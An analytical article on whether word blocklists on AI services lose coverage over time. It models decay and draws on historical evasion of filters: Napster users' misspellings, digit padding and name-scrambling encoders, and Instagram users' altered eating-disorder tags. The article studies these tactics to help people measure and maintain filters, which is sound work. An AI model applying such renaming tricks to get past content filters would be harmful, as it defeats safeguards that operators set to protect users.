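# Do banned-word lists on AI systems decay? What the history of substitute words online predicts

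## What a blocklist is and how its decay would show

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns that makes a system refuse, hide or delete any text containing them. Chat rooms, social networks and spam filters have relied on such lists, and companies that offer AI models now provide them as a standard feature. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers of Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, block up to 10,000 words and short phrases of their choice, according to its *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. An allowlist does the reverse, letting through only the words or phrases on it.

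When a service bans a word, some users express the same meaning with a misspelling, a sound-alike, an emoji, a code word or a description. On a public platform these substitutes can spread among users, and a blocklist that nobody updates may then catch less each year. It is less clear that this happens on AI systems, where most conversations are private and users seldom see how others phrase things. Finding out requires a clear idea of what a blocklist does and which measurements would show it catching less.

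### How software matches a list

The simplest method is an exact string search, which looks for the same characters in the same order anywhere in a text. The sample list in Microsoft's *use blocklist*, a guide for developers using the company's moderation service, has two entries, "bleed" and "blood". An exact search for "bleed" also finds "bleeding", which the operator probably wants to catch, and "nosebleed", which the operator probably does not.

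Whole-word matching requires a word boundary on both sides of the term, so an entry for "bleed" ignores "nosebleed" but also misses "bleeding". Stream, a company that sells chat and moderation software, matches whole words and ignores capitalization and adjacent punctuation, so the entry "dogs" matches "Dogs, are great". TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering*, a filter for text going into and out of AI models, also matches whole words and ignores capitalization by default.

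A pattern, or regular expression, can match many different strings. The pattern `bl[e3]+d` stands for "bl", then one or more characters that are each "e" or "3", then "d". It matches "bleed", "bl33d" and "bleeeed", and also "bled". In Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, customers mark each entry as an exact match or a regular expression.

With normalisation, the software rewrites text in a standard form before matching, for example by turning digits back into letters, removing accents or cutting off endings. Stream's word lists can detect plurals and "leet speak", in which digits replace letters.

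The table shows the four methods applied to the entry "bleed". Only the exact search is case-sensitive. The normalisation step turns digits into letters and removes "-ing".

| Text | Exact string | Whole word | Pattern `bl[e3]+d` | Whole word after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bleed | match | match | match | match |
| Bleed! | no | match | match | match |
| bleeding | match | no | match | match |
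| nosebleed | match | no | match | no |
| bl33d | no | no | match | match |
| leak red | no | no | no | no |

A blocklist compares strings, so it will not find "leak red" until somebody adds the phrase. A classifier, a trained model that judges the meaning of a whole message, might find it on the first day. Microsoft calls its own classifiers "sufficient for most content moderation needs" and presents lists as an addition for terms that matter to a particular customer. Its service returns list matches and classifier scores separately, and a customer can set it to stop at a list match without running the classifiers. A list may therefore catch less over time while the service as a whole lets through no more than before, because the classifier catches what the list misses.

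### Where the list sits in an AI service

Developers can run a list over the training data and remove documents that contain listed terms. Users never encounter that list, so they cannot test it or write around it, but documents that already use substitute words will slip through. Once the model is in use, a prompt filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the system's response before the user sees it. Customers following Microsoft's *use blocklists* can apply their own list or a ready-made list of English profanity to either filter. AWS also lets customers apply a list to either filter and decide whether a match blocks the text or only returns a notice.

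How a list could decay depends on whether it checks prompts or outputs. Users can reword a prompt directly, but the model writes the output, so they can influence its wording only by asking.

How current a list stays also depends on who owns it. AWS describes its profanity list as continually updated, whereas a customer's own list stays the same until the customer edits it. Editing isn't technically difficult, and changes to a list in Microsoft's moderation service usually take effect within five minutes. If a custom list goes unchanged for a year, the most likely reason is that nobody has looked at it.

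### Evasion, the euphemism treadmill and slang

A blocklist can become less effective because people are evading it or because the language has changed for reasons unrelated to any filter. These two causes are easy to confuse.

In evasion, a user who knows or suspects that a filter exists deliberately picks a form that will pass it while staying clear to the intended reader. One example is algospeak, the substitute words that users adopt because they believe an automated system penalises the ordinary word. Criminal slang is a similar, older practice. The linguist Kate Burridge, in *Euphemism and Language Change*, draws on a White House glossary of more than 2,300 street terms for drugs and drug activity, among them "lemonade" for drugs of poor quality. She attributes the high turnover of these terms to secrecy, because users have to replace a term once outsiders learn it. A frozen blocklist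 puts users under much less pressure, since those who have found a substitute that works have no reason to look for another. The list therefore loses coverage mainly as more people learn the same substitute.

The euphemism treadmill is a cycle in which speakers adopt a polite word for an uncomfortable subject, the word takes on the subject's stigma, and speakers then want a new polite word. Kapron-King and Xu (2021), in *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism*, credit the name to the psychologist Steven Pinker. The observation is older; Burridge quotes Otto Jespersen, who in 1905 called this "the usual destiny of euphemisms". Standard examples are "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron", which doctors once used to classify intelligence, as Cambridge University Press' *ableist language and the euphemism treadmill* (2020) recounts.

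The treadmill usually turns slowly. "Geriatric" began in the 1920s as a neutral description and had become contemptuous in everyday use by the 1960s. Some expressions don't change this way. "Pass away" has remained polite since the 14th century, and Burridge regards the long life of such expressions as something of a mystery. On a list of insults, the treadmill reduces coverage even when no user is trying to evade the list, because words that were harmless when the operator wrote it later become insults.

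Slang also turns over because its words stop marking who belongs to a group once they are old or everybody knows them. Eble, in *words that shouldn't be?*, describes the purpose of student slang as sociability, and her collection from the University of North Carolina consists largely of words for accepting or rejecting other people. Burridge cites a study of student slang at the same university in which fewer than 10% of the expressions lasted fifteen years.

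In a broader sample of words, the losses look milder. In *Slangvolution*, Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022) compared how often 100 slang words and 100 other words appeared on Twitter in 2010 and 2020. After correction for the platform's growth, the mean logarithm of the ratio of 2020 to 2010 frequency was −0.486 for slang and +0.533 for the other words. A typical slang word therefore fell to about 62% of its earlier frequency, while a typical other word rose to about 170%. The slang words varied widely, however, and some of them had the largest gains in the sample.

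### Coverage and half-life

Coverage is the share of messages carrying the targeted meaning that contain at least one listed term. Let C(t) be the coverage of an unchanged list t months after launch. If users send 1,000 targeted messages in a month and 800 of them contain a listed term, coverage is 80%.

The measure has to be a share because a count of blocked messages can fall both when people evade the list and when they lose interest in the topic. Kapron-King and Xu had the same problem when they tested the old claim that women use more euphemisms than men. They divided the count of each euphemism by the combined count of the euphemism and the blunter word it replaces. Women used both "lady" and "woman" more often than men did, so raw counts would have suggested that women favored the euphemism. Yet in three of the four collections of text, men chose "lady" over "woman" at a clearly higher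 rate than women did for almost the whole period. To calculate a share for a blocklist, somebody has to find the targeted messages that contain no listed term, which the list itself cannot do.

The simplest model of decay is

C(t) = C₀ · exp(−λt)

where C₀ is the coverage on launch day and λ (lambda) is the rate of decay. It follows from a single assumption, that the same proportion of the remaining coverage disappears in every month. The half-life, the time in which the list loses half its coverage, is then ln 2 / λ, or about 0.693 / λ. Students of language history use a similar quantity. In *Linguistic evidence supports date for Homeric epics*, a word's rate of replacement is the instantaneous rate at which an unrelated word takes over its meaning, as "dog" took over from the Old English "hund".

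Take an invented list that covers 80% of targeted messages at launch and 60% after 12 months. Then

λ = ln(0.80 / 0.60) / 12 ≈ 0.024 a month

and the half-life is 0.693 / 0.024, or about 29 months. If the decay stays steady, coverage will be 45% after two years and 40% after 29 months.

The slang figures give a rough idea of the background rate, which is the decay to expect without a filter. Survival of under 10% after fifteen years implies a half-life below four and a half years, if the losses were steady. The Twitter average implies a half-life of about fourteen years. Neither figure converts directly into coverage. Keidar and colleagues give the example of "duckface", a pose for photographs that was common in the early 2010s. The word has become much rarer, but if that is because people talk less about the pose, a list containing "duckface" may cover the remaining messages as well as ever.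 Still, a list of slang should lose some coverage even if nobody tries to evade it, and only decay beyond the background rate is evidence of evasion.

### Why real losses may come in jumps

Assuming a constant λ is convenient, but linguists have had trouble with a similar assumption. In the 1950s Morris Swadesh proposed that languages replace their core vocabulary at a constant rate, about 14% per thousand years, and used the rate to date when languages separated. Bergsland and Vogt later found a rate of about 4% for Icelandic and as much as 20% for a form of Norwegian. Sergei Starostin attributed most of that difference to loanwords, mainly from Danish, but the constant rate did not regain acceptance.

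Rates also differ between words. *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* points out that the Indo-European languages all use related words for "two", while their words for "bird" have changed more often. On a blocklist, such differences make the overall decay rate slow over time. Suppose that half of the 80% launch coverage rests on terms with a half-life of six months and the other half on terms that never fade. Coverage falls to 50% after one year. An analyst who fitted a single λ to that year would predict 31% after two years, but the true figure would be about 43%, because most of the remaining coverage would come from terms that never fade.

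A blocklist's coverage can also drop suddenly. *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies* reports that Atkinson and colleagues attributed between 9.5% and 33% of vocabulary change in three language families to bursts around the points where languages split. That evidence concerns change over centuries, and most of the change was gradual. The way evasion spreads is a better reason to expect sudden drops online. One person finds a substitute, a few others copy it, and then a widely read post may teach it to thousands in a week. Afterwards coverage can stay level for months, or even recover as new users arrive who have never heard of the substitute.

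Two readings can't distinguish steady decay from a sudden drop. The invented list could have stayed at 80% for eleven months and dropped to 60% in the twelfth, and its two readings would still give a λ of 0.024. But if no second substitute caught on, coverage after two years would be 60% instead of the 45% expected under steady decay. With more readings, an analyst can plot the logarithm of coverage against time. Steady decay gives a straight line with slope −λ, while sudden drops give a series of steps.

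### A low start and a fast fall

Low initial coverage (C₀) and a high decay rate (λ) are different faults, but we can't tell them apart with a single test. For example, a list whose coverage stays at 40% of targeted messages and a list that starts at 95% with a half-life of 9.6 months would both cover 40% after a year.

The list that never changed lacked common ways of expressing what it was meant to block from the start. It missed 60% of targeted messages on the day it went live, a share called its initial gap. It needs more terms, better normalisation or a classifier beside it, because regularly adding newly coined words would leave most of the gap open. The list that started at 95% was a good one and needs regular maintenance. This distinction is easy to miss when somebody publishes a phrase that gets past an AI filter. If the phrase would have worked on launch day, it is evidence of an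 initial gap, not of decay.

### Ageing through false positives

Lists also decay by blocking innocent messages. A word can acquire a harmless sense after the operator lists it, or the people it once insulted can adopt it for themselves. Burridge notes that many people now prefer "queer" because it includes groups that "gay" and "lesbian" leave out. A list that bans it as a slur will also block messages from people describing themselves.

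Which kind of ageing is worse may depend on the type of word. Keidar and colleagues found that slang words change their meaning less than other words do, even though their frequency swings more. For example, "duckface" became less common but kept its meaning, while "inclusive" gained a new one. This suggests that slang entries would tend to stop matching anything and ordinary words would tend to produce more false positives, although the study covered only 200 words and did not examine filters.

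As a blocklist decays, mistakes make up a larger share of what it blocks, even if no word changes meaning. Suppose the invented list catches 800 targeted messages a month at launch and also blocks 200 innocent ones, so one block in five is a mistake. If a year later it catches 600 and still blocks 200 innocent ones, one block in four is a mistake. Updating the list can make this worse. For example, adding "lemonade" to a drugs list catches some messages that use it as a code word, but also blocks recipes.

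For AI services, the first question is whether an unchanged list has a measurable λ, distinguishable from zero and from the ordinary drift of slang. If it does, the second is whether that λ is similar to the λ of lists on public platforms, where users can see each other's substitutes succeed.

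## Word filters before social media: Usenet, AOL and Napster

The evidence from the 1990s is almost entirely anecdotal, drawn from news stories, users' recollections and one designer's memoir. It includes no count of how many targeted messages the early filters caught or missed. Records are far better for Napster, a music-sharing service that had to filter song names under a court order in 2001. This is because Napster had to tell a judge what it was blocking, while the record companies tried to prove that the filter did not work.

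### Usenet, AOL and chat for children

Usenet, a network of discussion groups that started in 1980, had no central operator who could ban a word. Readers could keep a kill file, a personal list of names and words, and their software hid any post that matched it. Writers couldn't see other people's kill files, so they couldn't test a substitute word against them. They had more reason to worry about strangers who searched the whole network for a keyword and replied wherever it appeared. In early 1994 an account named Serdar Argic answered posts about Turkey with long polemics about Armenia and, according to Usenet lore, also answered posts about Thanksgiving dinner. Some users put asterisks in keywords like this to avoid attracting replies.

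Usenet users also disguised text openly with ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "joke" becomes "wbxr". They used it for offensive jokes and plot spoilers, usually with a label, and many newsreading programs could decode it with a keystroke. Its purpose was to let readers decide whether to look, though it would also have defeated a word filter.

Commercial services did filter centrally. From 1992, Prodigy scanned notes for 30 to 50 objectionable words and returned any that contained one to its author (Thompson, 1995, *‘Breast’ Ruled Decent, Let Back On-Line*). America Online (AOL), then the largest such service in the United States, did not publish its list. In late November 1995, it began deleting subscribers' profiles that contained the word "breast", including those of cancer patients who used the service to find each other. After several days of protests,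 AOL called the ban an error.

One subscriber asked sarcastically whether patients now had to call themselves "hooter cancer survivors". Neither Thompson nor Calhoun, in *The Body Politic*, mentions anybody adopting the phrase. Calhoun notes that AOL allowed "hooter", so anyone who wanted to be vulgar had a substitute from the first day.

In 1996 AOL's registration system rejected residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, because the filter found an obscene word inside the name. An exact search for "bleed" matches "nosebleed" for the same reason. According to Vice's *Life on the Internet Is Hard When Your Last Name Is Butts*, AOL invented a substitute word itself instead of fixing the filter, announcing that it would call the town "Sconthorpe".

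Allowlists can be evaded too. Randy Farmer, a designer of early virtual worlds, gives an example in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007). Around 1996, Disney asked his company how to build an online world that was safe for children, and somebody suggested letting them assemble sentences from a menu of harmless words. Disney's project manager had already seen this fail at KA-Worlds, an earlier project at another company, where a 14-year-old boy took only minutes to produce "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny." The story is secondhand and concerns a single boy, but it shows how a user can combine harmless words into a sexual sentence.

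Disney's Toontown later limited players to complete, prewritten sentences. Two players who wanted to chat freely had to exchange a secret code, which Disney expected children to hand over on paper. Some players invited each other to their virtual houses instead and spelled out the code by rearranging the furniture, one character at a time.

### What Napster had to block

Napster kept a central index of the music files on its users' computers. When users logged in, their software uploaded the names of the files they were willing to share. Other users searched those names and copied the files directly from each other's computers. Napster's servers did not examine the music.

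On March 5, 2001, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ordered Napster to block songs belonging to the record companies that were suing it. For each song, the companies had to supply the artist, the title and at least one file name found on Napster. Napster then had three business days to block it, and both sides had to take reasonable measures to identify variations in spelling.

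Napster users chose their own file names, so they could change them. A new name had to differ enough from the blocked one to pass the filter, but stay similar enough for a stranger to find the file. Napster's lawyers argued that the need for recognizable names would limit evasion, because variants would eventually look so little like the original titles that nobody would share the files.

### The filter, stage by stage

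Napster ran two checks on each file name at log-in, according to its first compliance report, dated March 12 (Napster, 2001). In the first, the server converted a name such as "Metallica—Sad But True.mp3" to lowercase, removed the punctuation and split it into words. It then looked for listed artists and titles anywhere in that sequence, and blocked the file only if it found an artist together with one of that artist's listed titles. The pairing was necessary because at least five different songs were called "Sad But True", and only one was Metallica's.

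The second check compared the whole file name with names that the record companies had reported. Napster first normalised both, converting them to lower case and removing folder names, the ".mp3" ending, punctuation and spaces. "Metallica - Enter Sandman.mp3" became "metallicaentersandman". Normalising the reported names and removing duplicates reduced them from about 6 million to some 115,000. Normalisation did not remove digits, so a user could get past this check by adding a "2".

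Napster then added a search block. Its third compliance report, dated April 3, described the block and answered the record companies' complaints (Napster, 2001). A search for "Metallica" and "Enter Sandman", or for any listed variant of those names, now returned nothing, even if matching files had got into the index. The block resembles a prompt filter on an AI service.

Napster also started matching pairs of keywords instead of complete names. From "Jimi Hendrix – Purple Haze", for example, it might select "Jimi", "Hendrix", "Purple" and "Haze", and the filter would then block any file whose name contained both "Jimi" and "Purple". Users could no longer get past the filter by adding, dropping or reordering words, but it would also block an unrelated song whose file name contained both keywords. Napster had to select the keywords for each song individually and called the work "onerous and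 time-consuming".

Some Napster users added digits to titles to get past the filter, as in "Jimi Hendrix, All2 Along2 the2 Watchtower2". Napster changed the filter's normalisation to treat each added digit as a separate word, which left "Hendrix" and "Watchtower" for the keyword match. It also made the filter ignore two symbols that users typed instead of an apostrophe, and recognise certain foreign characters that they had put into names. Each rule covered every title altered in the same way, without a new entry on the list.

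Ordinary misspellings follow no such rule, so Napster paid $750,000 for six months of access to Gracenote's list of them. Gracenote, a company with a large database of music titles, had about 140,000 variants of artists' names and about 3 million variants of artist and title combinations. It had 50 variants for the band 'N Sync alone.

The Gracenote data are good evidence of an initial gap. Napster signed the agreement on March 12, about a week after it started blocking songs, and users could not have coined 3 million variants in a week. Most must have come from people who typed a name carelessly when there was no filter to evade. Boulton (2001) reports in *Napster Never Said it Would Be Easy* that the data even included "Fade 2 Black" for Metallica's "Fade to Black". An investigator who found that spelling on Napster in April might have mistaken it for a response to the filter.

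### Three weeks of additions

The table shows how the list grew. The figures for March 20 come from Napster's *Media Q&A for Compliance Report*, and the others come from the two compliance reports.

| Date in 2001 | Artist and title pairs | Normalised file names | Spelling variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12 | about 26,000 | about 115,000 | no total given |
| March 20 | 228,569 | 1,301,104 | 3,977, found by hand |
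| April 3 | 311,504 | 1,717,602 | about 142,000 |

The number of pairs grew twelvefold, mainly because the record companies kept sending more songs. By late March they had supplied the names of more than 675,000 works and at least 8 million files, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Napster Compliance Under Fire*. The number of variants is a better measure of the effort against substitute words, but much of its increase coincided with the arrival of Gracenote's old misspellings. A list's rapid growth therefore may not show how fast users are inventing new forms.

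Building and maintaining Napster's filter took a lot of labor. Employees had spent more than 2,700 hours building it by March 12. By April 3 the company had hired 15 more people to find and enter variants, and this work occupied about 30% of its staff. New entries took effect slowly because the servers loaded them only once every 24 hours. The servers had to restart each time, which disconnected millions of users. Microsoft's moderation service, by comparison, usually takes five minutes to apply new entries.

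The list contained many mistakes. Napster estimated that about 10% of the 8 million file names from the largest group of record companies did not match the songs listed beside them. One entry for "Fun, Fun, Fun" by the Beach Boys pointed to "Sex on the Beach" by the Venga Boys, which somebody had stored in a folder called "fun stuff". Correct entries also blocked the wrong files. The block on Metallica's "Enter Sandman" removed Pat Boone's cover and live recordings that Metallica had not asked Napster to remove. Napster said the filter may have wrongly blocked hundreds of thousands of works. Napster had an interest in a high figure because it was arguing against a stricter filter, but musicians who wanted their songs on the service also told the court that the filter had removed them.

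### How renamings spread

Boulton reported that people had been filling message boards with suggestions for evading Napster's filter for two weeks before it blocked its first song. One was to rename the song "For Your Eyes Only" as "For Your I's Only". In early March The Daily Pennsylvanian, a student newspaper, told its readers that they could still find Metallica by spelling the name with one "l", and mentioned a website that converted names automatically. Some users therefore already knew several ways around the filter when it began. They could also test it easily, because a renamed file that showed up in a search had passed.

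The record companies' examples of file names that got past the filter, quoted in Napster's third report, include "John Llennon-Imagine", "Beatles – Let t Be" and "Beatles-Eight (piss-off RIAA) Days a Week". The last was certainly deliberate, since the RIAA (Recording Industry Association of America) represented the companies. "Lucy and the sky with diamonds" looks more like an honest mistake. Often the file name alone is not enough to tell whether a change was deliberate.

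When people misspell a song's name in their own ways, anyone searching for it has to guess the new spelling. A shared rule avoids this. Aimster, a company that combined file sharing with AOL's instant messaging, released a program called the Pig Encoder, which moved the first letter of a name to the end. "Metallica" would become "etallicam", as anybody who knew the rule could predict. The encoder gave users thousands of substitute words without their having to learn any of them.

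The same regularity made the encoded names easy to block, because Napster needed only one rule to recognize them all. Napster reported on March 12 that it had a way to do this, and Aimster withdrew the program at Napster's request. Other programs took its place. Out-Law's *Napster struggles to control files and rivals* describes a similar encoder called NapCameBack and a program named Catnap, which scrambled file names completely before they reached Napster but let other Catnap users search for the files normally. This removed the limit Napster's lawyers were counting on, because a name could now be unrecognizable to the filter but still readable to anyone with the right software.

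Accounts differ on how long Pig Latin worked. Weiser (2001), in *The Napster Pig Latin Revolt*, wrote that it defeated the filter for well over a month and that several teenagers admitted to using it. Napster's report suggests that the company had a countermeasure within days. Both accounts could be true, since Napster had blocked the output of one program, and people who wrote Pig Latin by hand or used another encoder might have followed slightly different rules.

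Napster began reviewing its public boards for posts that explained how to get around the filter. It deleted those posts, stopped users from posting anonymously, and changed its terms of service so that it could expel anyone who disguised a file name. The record companies said that users also exchanged such tips in Napster's chat rooms, but Napster kept no record of those conversations. The boards clearly helped disguised file names spread, but there is no way to tell how many users learned a trick there rather than from a program, a newspaper or a friend.

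### The two sides' figures

On March 27 the RIAA told the court that Napster's filter was failing. It had tested about 7,000 copyrighted works and found at least 70% of them under their correct titles and the rest under slight variations, according to a news report on ido.bi. A week later Napster replied that its improvements had reduced the 70% to zero. It said most of the same searches for the remaining works now returned nothing, and the others almost always returned only "unusual variants".

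The two claims don't contradict each other, because the RIAA ran its searches before Napster had finished changing the filter. The drop to zero also doesn't show that Napster had removed the files from its index. Napster described the 70% as works that the companies found by searching for the actual names of the artist and song. The files themselves could still have had misspelled names, because Napster's search engine accepted inexact matches and its filter did not. Hits Daily Double's *RIAA Smokes Napster Filter* reports that the RIAA complained about this difference, and also that users could search by artist or title alone. Once Napster blocked searches for listed artist-title pairs, typing the correct artist and title would return nothing, even if the misspelled files were still in the index.

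Napster had a reason to make its filter match more strictly than its search engine. A person can ignore the wrong songs in search results, but a filter that matched as loosely would delete them too. When a witness for the record companies searched for "Abracadabra", the 20 results included different works by at least six artists.

Napster also reported that the average user had listed 220 songs before the filter and fewer than half as many by April 3. A week earlier, Napster's chief executive, Hank Barry, had said that the average had fallen from 198 files to 74 and the index had shrunk from 370 million files to 160 million, according to CNNfn's *Napster not complying* (2001). Dividing Barry's totals by his averages gives about 1.9 million users connected at once before the filter and 2.2 million afterward, so the index did not shrink because people were leaving. Some were trying alternatives,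 though. Out-Law cites an estimate that daily users of Gnutella, a file-sharing system with no central index to filter, rose from between 10,000 and 20,000 to 250,000.

The halving shows that the filter removed many files, but it does not measure coverage. Files blocked by mistake make the filter look more effective, and the remaining 74 or 110 files per user could have been legal music, songs that nobody had reported yet or listed songs under new names. To measure coverage, someone would have had to take a random sample of files from users' computers, listen to each one and check how many of the listed songs the filter had blocked. Even then, two such samples would not have given a half-life, because Napster changed the list every day.

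### From names to sound

The RIAA wanted Napster either to identify files by their content or to adopt a "filter-in" system, an allowlist of songs users could share. Napster objected to both main ways of checking content.

One was the checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from all the data in a file. It does not depend on the file's name, but the slightest change to the data produces a different code. Even copying the same song from a CD twice can produce two different checksums. Metallica's lawyers had sent Napster 470,846 different checksums for about 96 songs, or nearly 5,000 per song. Users could also change a file's checksum with free software. A list of checksums therefore had the same weakness as a list of names, since each could catch only exact matches and the variants were endless.

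The other was the audio fingerprint, which records measurable features of the sound. According to eWeek, a fingerprint took up between a few hundred and a few thousand bytes, and companies selling the technology said that nobody could change it without noticeably changing the music. Fingerprints are harder to evade than filters on song names, because renaming a song is easy and leaves the music intact, whereas disguising its sound may spoil it. David Wagner, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, still expected songs to get through. Operators of video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 have a similar choice between checking the words of a request and checking the resulting video.

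On April 3 Napster told the court that fingerprinting was too new, probably too slow and limited to a small fraction of commonly played songs. At a hearing that month Judge Patel called the company's filtering "disgraceful" and appointed a technical expert to advise her, as Out-Law reported. On April 20 Napster announced an agreement with Relatable, whose software could recognize "Fade to Black" even when the file was named "Adefay otay Ackblay".

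Napster later switched off file transfers while it installed and debugged a fingerprint filter. On July 11 Patel ordered it to keep transfers off. The new filter blocked 99.4% of the material it was supposed to block, but she ruled that this was not enough, according to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*. At that rate, 60,000 of every 10 million attempts to share listed songs would have succeeded.

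Napster appealed, arguing that its duty to police the service extended only to file names. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002). Judge Robert Beezer wrote that the text-based filter had "proved to be vulnerable to user-defined variations in file names". Because the fingerprint filter did not rely on names, the district court could require Napster to use it. The Ninth Circuit also upheld the demand that Napster do everything feasible to reduce the number of missed files to zero, but only for songs the record companies had properly reported. Napster had not met that standard even with fingerprints, and the shutdown order stood.

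## Instagram's ban on eating-disorder tags in 2012

In April 2012 Instagram restricted tags that users attached to posts promoting eating disorders. A tag, or hashtag, is a word after a # sign that strangers can search for to find the post. Researchers later counted how often users wrote the restricted tags normally and how often they altered them, which nobody did for Napster's song names.

Instagram stopped returning search results for some tags used by pro-eating-disorder communities, whose members treat anorexia or bulimia as a way of living instead of an illness. Users could still post the banned tags. The Next Web (2012) reported that warnings on other tags would follow in a later update. These were tags that people associated with self-harm but did not necessarily use to promote it, according to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*. Anyone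 who searched for one saw a notice with a link to help and could then continue to the posts.

### Finding the altered tags

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) is a study of 2.4 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014. The team collected the posts in late 2014, when Instagram no longer returned results for many of the tags they wanted. According to *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a second study of the same posts, the team instead started from nine related tags that were still searchable, looked at which other tags appeared beside them, and discarded the ambiguous ones and those about recovery. The remaining 72 tags led to 6.5 million posts.

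Among the 200 most common tags in those posts, the team found eight that Instagram had banned and nine that it had given a warning. The team then wrote a search pattern for each of the 17, and two people checked by hand which matches were variants of the original. They agreed almost perfectly (κ = .98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This produced 672 variants, about 40 for each original. The 2.4 million posts are those with at least one original or variant.

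Users changed a vowel, repeated a letter, spelled the word by its sound or added digits to the end. The patterns also matched plurals, adjectives and foreign spellings of ordinary medical terms. People write these forms whether or not a filter exists, so "variant" here covers both deliberate disguises and words that a list of 17 exact strings would have missed from the start.

Stewart and colleagues measured how much each variant differed from the original word by edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. "Bl33d" is at distance 2 from "bleed". The table leaves out the few variants beyond distance 4, and a post can count in more than one row.

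| Edit distance from the original | Number of variants | Share of posts with such a variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

Chancellor and colleagues found that later variants tended to be further from the original spelling, with time explaining 20% to 34% of the variance in distance. The second study's regression also showed a shift toward more distant variants. The odds that a post contained a variant at distance 4 rose by 4.2% a week, which compounds to a more than eightfold increase in a year, while the odds for distance 1 fell by about 7% a year.

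Edit distance exaggerates how strange users' spellings became. The most common variants at distances 3 and 4 add a short number to the original tag, with or without an underscore. "Bleed_123" would be at distance 4 from "bleed", yet anybody can read it, and a filter that strips digits and punctuation would match it without a new entry. Napster had written a rule of that kind in 2001. A filter that tolerated one wrong character would also have caught most posts with a variant, but for short tags it would have blocked many harmless words too.

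### Bans compared with warnings

After Instagram acted, use of the banned tags fell by 13% to 78%, with a mean of 52%. Use of the tags that carried a warning rose by 9% to 37%. Stevie Chancellor, who led the study, said in Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* that people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms", but that overstates an average fall of about half. Many users kept posting tags that no longer worked in a search. Perhaps they had not noticed, or they wanted to label their posts for existing followers.

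The difference between the two groups is what one would expect if users respond to losing search results but mostly ignore warnings. However, Instagram did not assign tags to the groups at random. It banned those that most clearly promoted eating disorders and put warnings on broader ones, which more kinds of people used. Instagram was also growing fast, from 1 million users to 15 million during 2011 according to BuzzFeed News, and this growth may account for some of the rise in the warned tags.

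*Social Media Use and Mental Health* summarizes a study of ambiguous self-harm tags from June 2014, in which only a third of the relevant tags triggered a warning on Instagram. The review *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* reports that such tags appeared after Instagram blocked searches for the plain term, and that the number of results for each grew substantially over 150 days.

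A warning about photographs with captive elephants offers a cleaner test, since hardly anybody has a reason to evade it. Harrington, Elwin and D'Cruze (2023), in *Elephant 'selfies'*, found 244 tags for such pictures, of which only five triggered the warning. The tag "elephantselfie" was one of them, but its plural was not. The five included the most popular tags, and the study's post counts, many of them approximate, suggest that they accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of all uses. The other tags were missing from the start, and an operator could have added them in an afternoon.

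The same study compared three pairs of similar tags, with the warning on only one tag in each pair. Commenters were no more critical of posts under the tags with the warning, and those posts received more likes. The warning appeared only to people who arrived through a tag search, so many viewers would never have seen it.

### How much a list of the original tags would match

Chancellor and colleagues include a table of the number of posts for each original tag and for its variants. They do not calculate coverage, the share of targeted messages that contain a listed term, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The estimate here groups each original tag with its variants and assumes a blocklist that contains only the originals and matches them exactly.

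| Tags on the list | Posts with an original tag | All posts in their groups | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned tags | 124,137 | 718,338 | 17% |
| Nine warned tags | 6,320,014 | 7,656,627 | 83% |
| All 17 | 6,444,151 | 8,374,965 | 77% |

Among the banned tags, posts with variants outnumbered posts with originals by nearly five to one. The paper reports that variants appeared in 70% fewer posts than the originals did, which is true of the bottom row but gives the impression that altered spellings were minor. Warned tags make up more than nine-tenths of that row, and users had little need to alter a tag that still worked.

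The 17% figure depends heavily on one banned tag. Without that tag and its variants, coverage for the other seven is 30%. To make that much difference, the group must contain around 300,000 posts or more, mostly with variants. The contrast with the warned tags remains when the group is excluded, but the 17% mainly reflects this one tag rather than what typically happens to a banned word.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The groups add up to 8.4 million posts in a dataset of 2.4 million, so the average post is counted about three and a half times. A post with a variant of one banned tag may also carry another banned tag in its normal spelling, and a real filter would catch that post. The figure for the banned tags is probably too low, because researchers could not search for those tags and would have missed posts with no other relevant tag. The figure for variants may also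 be too low, because they could count only the variants they had found.

Stewart and colleagues, who counted posts instead of groups, report that 51% of the 2.4 million posts contained a variant and none of the 17 original tags. That would put the full list's coverage at 49%, well below the 77% in the table. Both figures can be right only if the posts with original tags carried more than five of the 17 on average, which is a high number but possible if people put many tags on each post.

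Each of these percentages pools almost four years of posts, so none of them can separate an initial gap from decay.

### Twitter as a comparison, and a rough rate

The 2016 study had no control group, so the variants it found might have come from a general fashion for odd spellings. Stewart and colleagues therefore examined 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained one of the 17 tags or a known variant, none of which Twitter had restricted. Only 15.0% of the tweets contained a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts, and only 23 tweets contained one at a distance greater than 1. After April 2012, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram. On Twitter, the change was 3.4 points and not statistically significant.

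This is good evidence that the ban increased the use of variants. The comparison somewhat overstates Instagram's share, though, because the researchers compiled their list of variants from Instagram posts and would have missed any spelling used only on Twitter. The Twitter sample is also small and covers only about three months before the ban.

Much of the gap on Instagram existed before the ban. Variants appeared in 51.9% of posts over the whole period, and their share was 13.1 points higher after the ban than before it. The earlier share was therefore at least about 39%, provided that both averages give each post equal weight. On Twitter, the 15% arose without a ban. An exact list of the 17 original tags would have had a large gap on either service from the start, and the ban widened the gap on Instagram.

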